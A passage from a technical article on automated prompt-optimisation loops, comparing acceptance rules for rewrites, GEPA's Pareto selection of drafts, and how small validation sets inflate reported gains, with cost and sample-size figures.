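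The evidence for lock-in is less direct. After a loop had accepted one rewrite, the measured gains from later accepted rewrites were inflated less than the formula would predict for new questions, as expected if those rewrites had to beat an inflated score. But when Hu and Tang drew new questions in every round, the final result didn't improve. They tried this in only one setting, with three runs.

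### Do stricter rules do better?

Hu and Tang compared the usual rule, which accepts any revision with a higher score, with three rules that are more cautious. The last column shows how much lower true accuracy was at the end of the run.

| Rule | Condition for accepting the chosen rewrite | Loss compared with the usual rule, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Select, then confirm | It wins on half of the examples and beats the current draft on the other half | 1.6 points (standard error 1.2) |
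| Calibrated threshold | Its score rises, and its estimated true gain is positive given how often rewrites helped in a pilot run | 2.1 points (standard error 1.1) |
| Significance test | Its lead is statistically significant at the 5% level | 7.4 and 12.3 points for two models classifying questions |

None of the cautious rules beat the usual one over whole runs. The results for the first two are compatible with no difference, but the 95% interval for the calibrated threshold extends from a loss of 4.3 points to a gain of 0.1, so any benefit is probably very small.

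The significance test did badly because 16 examples are rarely enough to show that a gain is real. Even a rewrite that breaks no correct answers has to fix at least five wrong ones to pass, an apparent gain of 31 percentage points. The test therefore rejected many real improvements along with those due to chance.

Increasing the selection set from 16 to 256 examples raised the true gain in classifying questions from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one. It did not clearly improve results on school mathematics, where no method gained more than 3.1 points.

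### How GEPA keeps specialists

The loops above keep only one current draft, so they lose any rejected draft that was unusually good at one kind of question. GEPA keeps a pool of drafts instead. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues argue in *GEPA* (2025) that always revising the best draft can trap the search, because a loop that can't improve that draft has no other draft to revise.

Suppose the pool contains three drafts, each scored from 0 to 1 on three validation examples.

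| Draft | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.57 |

GEPA chooses the draft to revise in four steps:

1. It finds the best score on each example: 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0.
2. It lists the drafts that reached those scores. A and C tie on example 1, A wins example 2 and B wins example 3.
3. It removes any draft that another one *dominates*, meaning that the other is at least as good on every example and better on at least one. A dominates C, so C drops out.
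4. It counts the examples on which each remaining draft is best, two for A and one for B, and picks at random in that proportion. A has a two-thirds chance and B one third.

*Pareto selection* removes candidate C as a possible parent because A does at least as well on every example, even though C has a higher average than B. It keeps B, which solves the example on which A fails, so B's instructions may contain something A lacks. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) notes that Pareto selection can preserve access to such specialists. C stays in the pool because removal affects only the choice of parent, as *AdaGEPA* (2026) points out.

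GEPA then runs the chosen draft on a few training examples, and a model revises one of the draft's prompts using the results and feedback. GEPA adds the new draft to the pool only if it beats its parent on those same examples. The new draft may still score lower than its parent on the full validation set, so GEPA can build on a draft that is worse overall. At the end, GEPA returns the draft with the highest average score. The user benefits from B's strength only if a later draft combines it with A's. GEPA can also try to combine them by merging drafts directly.

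The entry test limits how much the pool can help. In the earlier example with $x$ and $y$, a test that required $J$ to rise would have kept both good first steps out of the pool.

Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA beat GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's parameters, by an average of 6% across six tasks, using up to 35 times fewer runs of the system. This shows that GEPA as a whole is efficient, but it doesn't show how much Pareto selection helps. *Feedback Descent* scored about as well as GEPA on prompts while keeping only the best draft.

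GEPA's validation scores are also vulnerable to luck. Hu and Tang ran it with Qwen3.5-4B answering the questions and the larger Qwen3.8-27B revising the prompts. With 16 validation examples, the reported gain in classifying questions was 38.8 points and the true gain 19.2. On bank messages, the figures were 18.8 and 1.2. When GEPA started from its own best prompt, it reported gains of 25 points on both tasks, but the true gains were only 1.6 and 4.1. (Agrawal and colleagues report results on separate test sets, so this doesn't mean that their published gains are inflated.)

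### How strict should acceptance be?

A strict rule can reject a real improvement when the test is too small to distinguish it from luck, and the results with the significance test show how serious this can be. A strict rule can also reject a worse draft that would have led to a better one. The evidence for this second problem is thinner, and includes the two weaker ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent.

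Accepting rewrites more loosely can also hurt, because most rewrites don't improve the draft. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of the rewrites in Hu and Tang's detailed runs improved on the current draft, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 13.5 points. A loop that keeps only one draft and accepts every loss in the hope of a later gain will therefore mostly accumulate losses.

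How large a gain to demand depends on these odds and on the noise. If the average true effect of a rewrite is $\mu$, and the scoring errors are independent, the best threshold for a single decision is

$$\tau = -\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}.$$

Suppose the average rewrite lowers accuracy by 5 points and the true effects have a spread of 5 points. If the scoring error is 10 points, the loop should accept a rewrite only when its measured gain is at least 20 points. If the error is 2.5 points, a gain of 1.25 is enough. A larger test reduces the scoring error, so the loop can safely accept smaller improvements. The formula ignores how an accepted draft affects later rounds, which may be why the calibrated threshold didn't improve whole runs.

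Two methods above avoid a fixed level of strictness by starting loose and tightening later. GEPA instead keeps weaker drafts in a pool along with the best one. The search can revise these weaker drafts without affecting users, who only get the draft the developer releases. For example, a developer could let the search explore programs that fail some old tests, but still require the released program to pass them all. Rollback and SCAFFOLD-CEGIS apply such checks at every revision, which makes more sense when each version goes straight into use.

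### Model calls and held-out examples

The studies test different tasks and report resource use in different units, so the figures below are a more reliable guide to which resources a developer needs than to which method uses the least.

| Change | Reported cost | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Local Prompt Optimization | One more step before each rewrite | No extra set |
| Section-by-section editing | A critique and a clean-up for each of five sections | No acceptance test |
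| Scope control with representative failures | 11,270 tokens before convergence, compared with 19,897 without either | Cases to measure the pass rate |
| STEVE | 2,378 model calls per run on counting objects | 20 old successes per round and a validation set |
| Target outputs | 747 to 2,122 model calls per run | 15 per round, with correct answers |
| GEPA | 1,080 to 12,700 model calls per run in the tests by Zhu and colleagues | 16 to 256 for validation in the tests by Hu and Tang |

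Nearly all of STEVE's calls go to the cheaper model that answers questions. A run costs about $4.05 by one estimate, though another table in the paper lists about $2.20 for what appears to be the same setup. Either amount is small for a prompt that a company will use thousands of times. The cost would be much higher for an agent that needs an hour per test task.

Using more held-out validation examples leaves less of the run budget for search. After 2,250 scored runs, GEPA had a pool of 91 drafts with 16 validation examples, but only 9 with 256. The true gains with 16 and 256 examples were similar, at 18.5 and 19.0 points on classifying questions and 3.7 and 0.8 points on bank messages. The larger set made the reported score far more accurate but did not produce a better prompt.

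Setting aside 64 examples that the loop never uses can give a developer a more accurate estimate of the gain without slowing the search. Scoring the first and current drafts on these examples takes 128 runs, a tenth of the number Hu and Tang's loop used to test rewrites with 16 examples. This separate scoring removed the average overstatement and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of that size can still hide a real improvement or a small loss, and detecting a difference of a few points would take several hundred examples.
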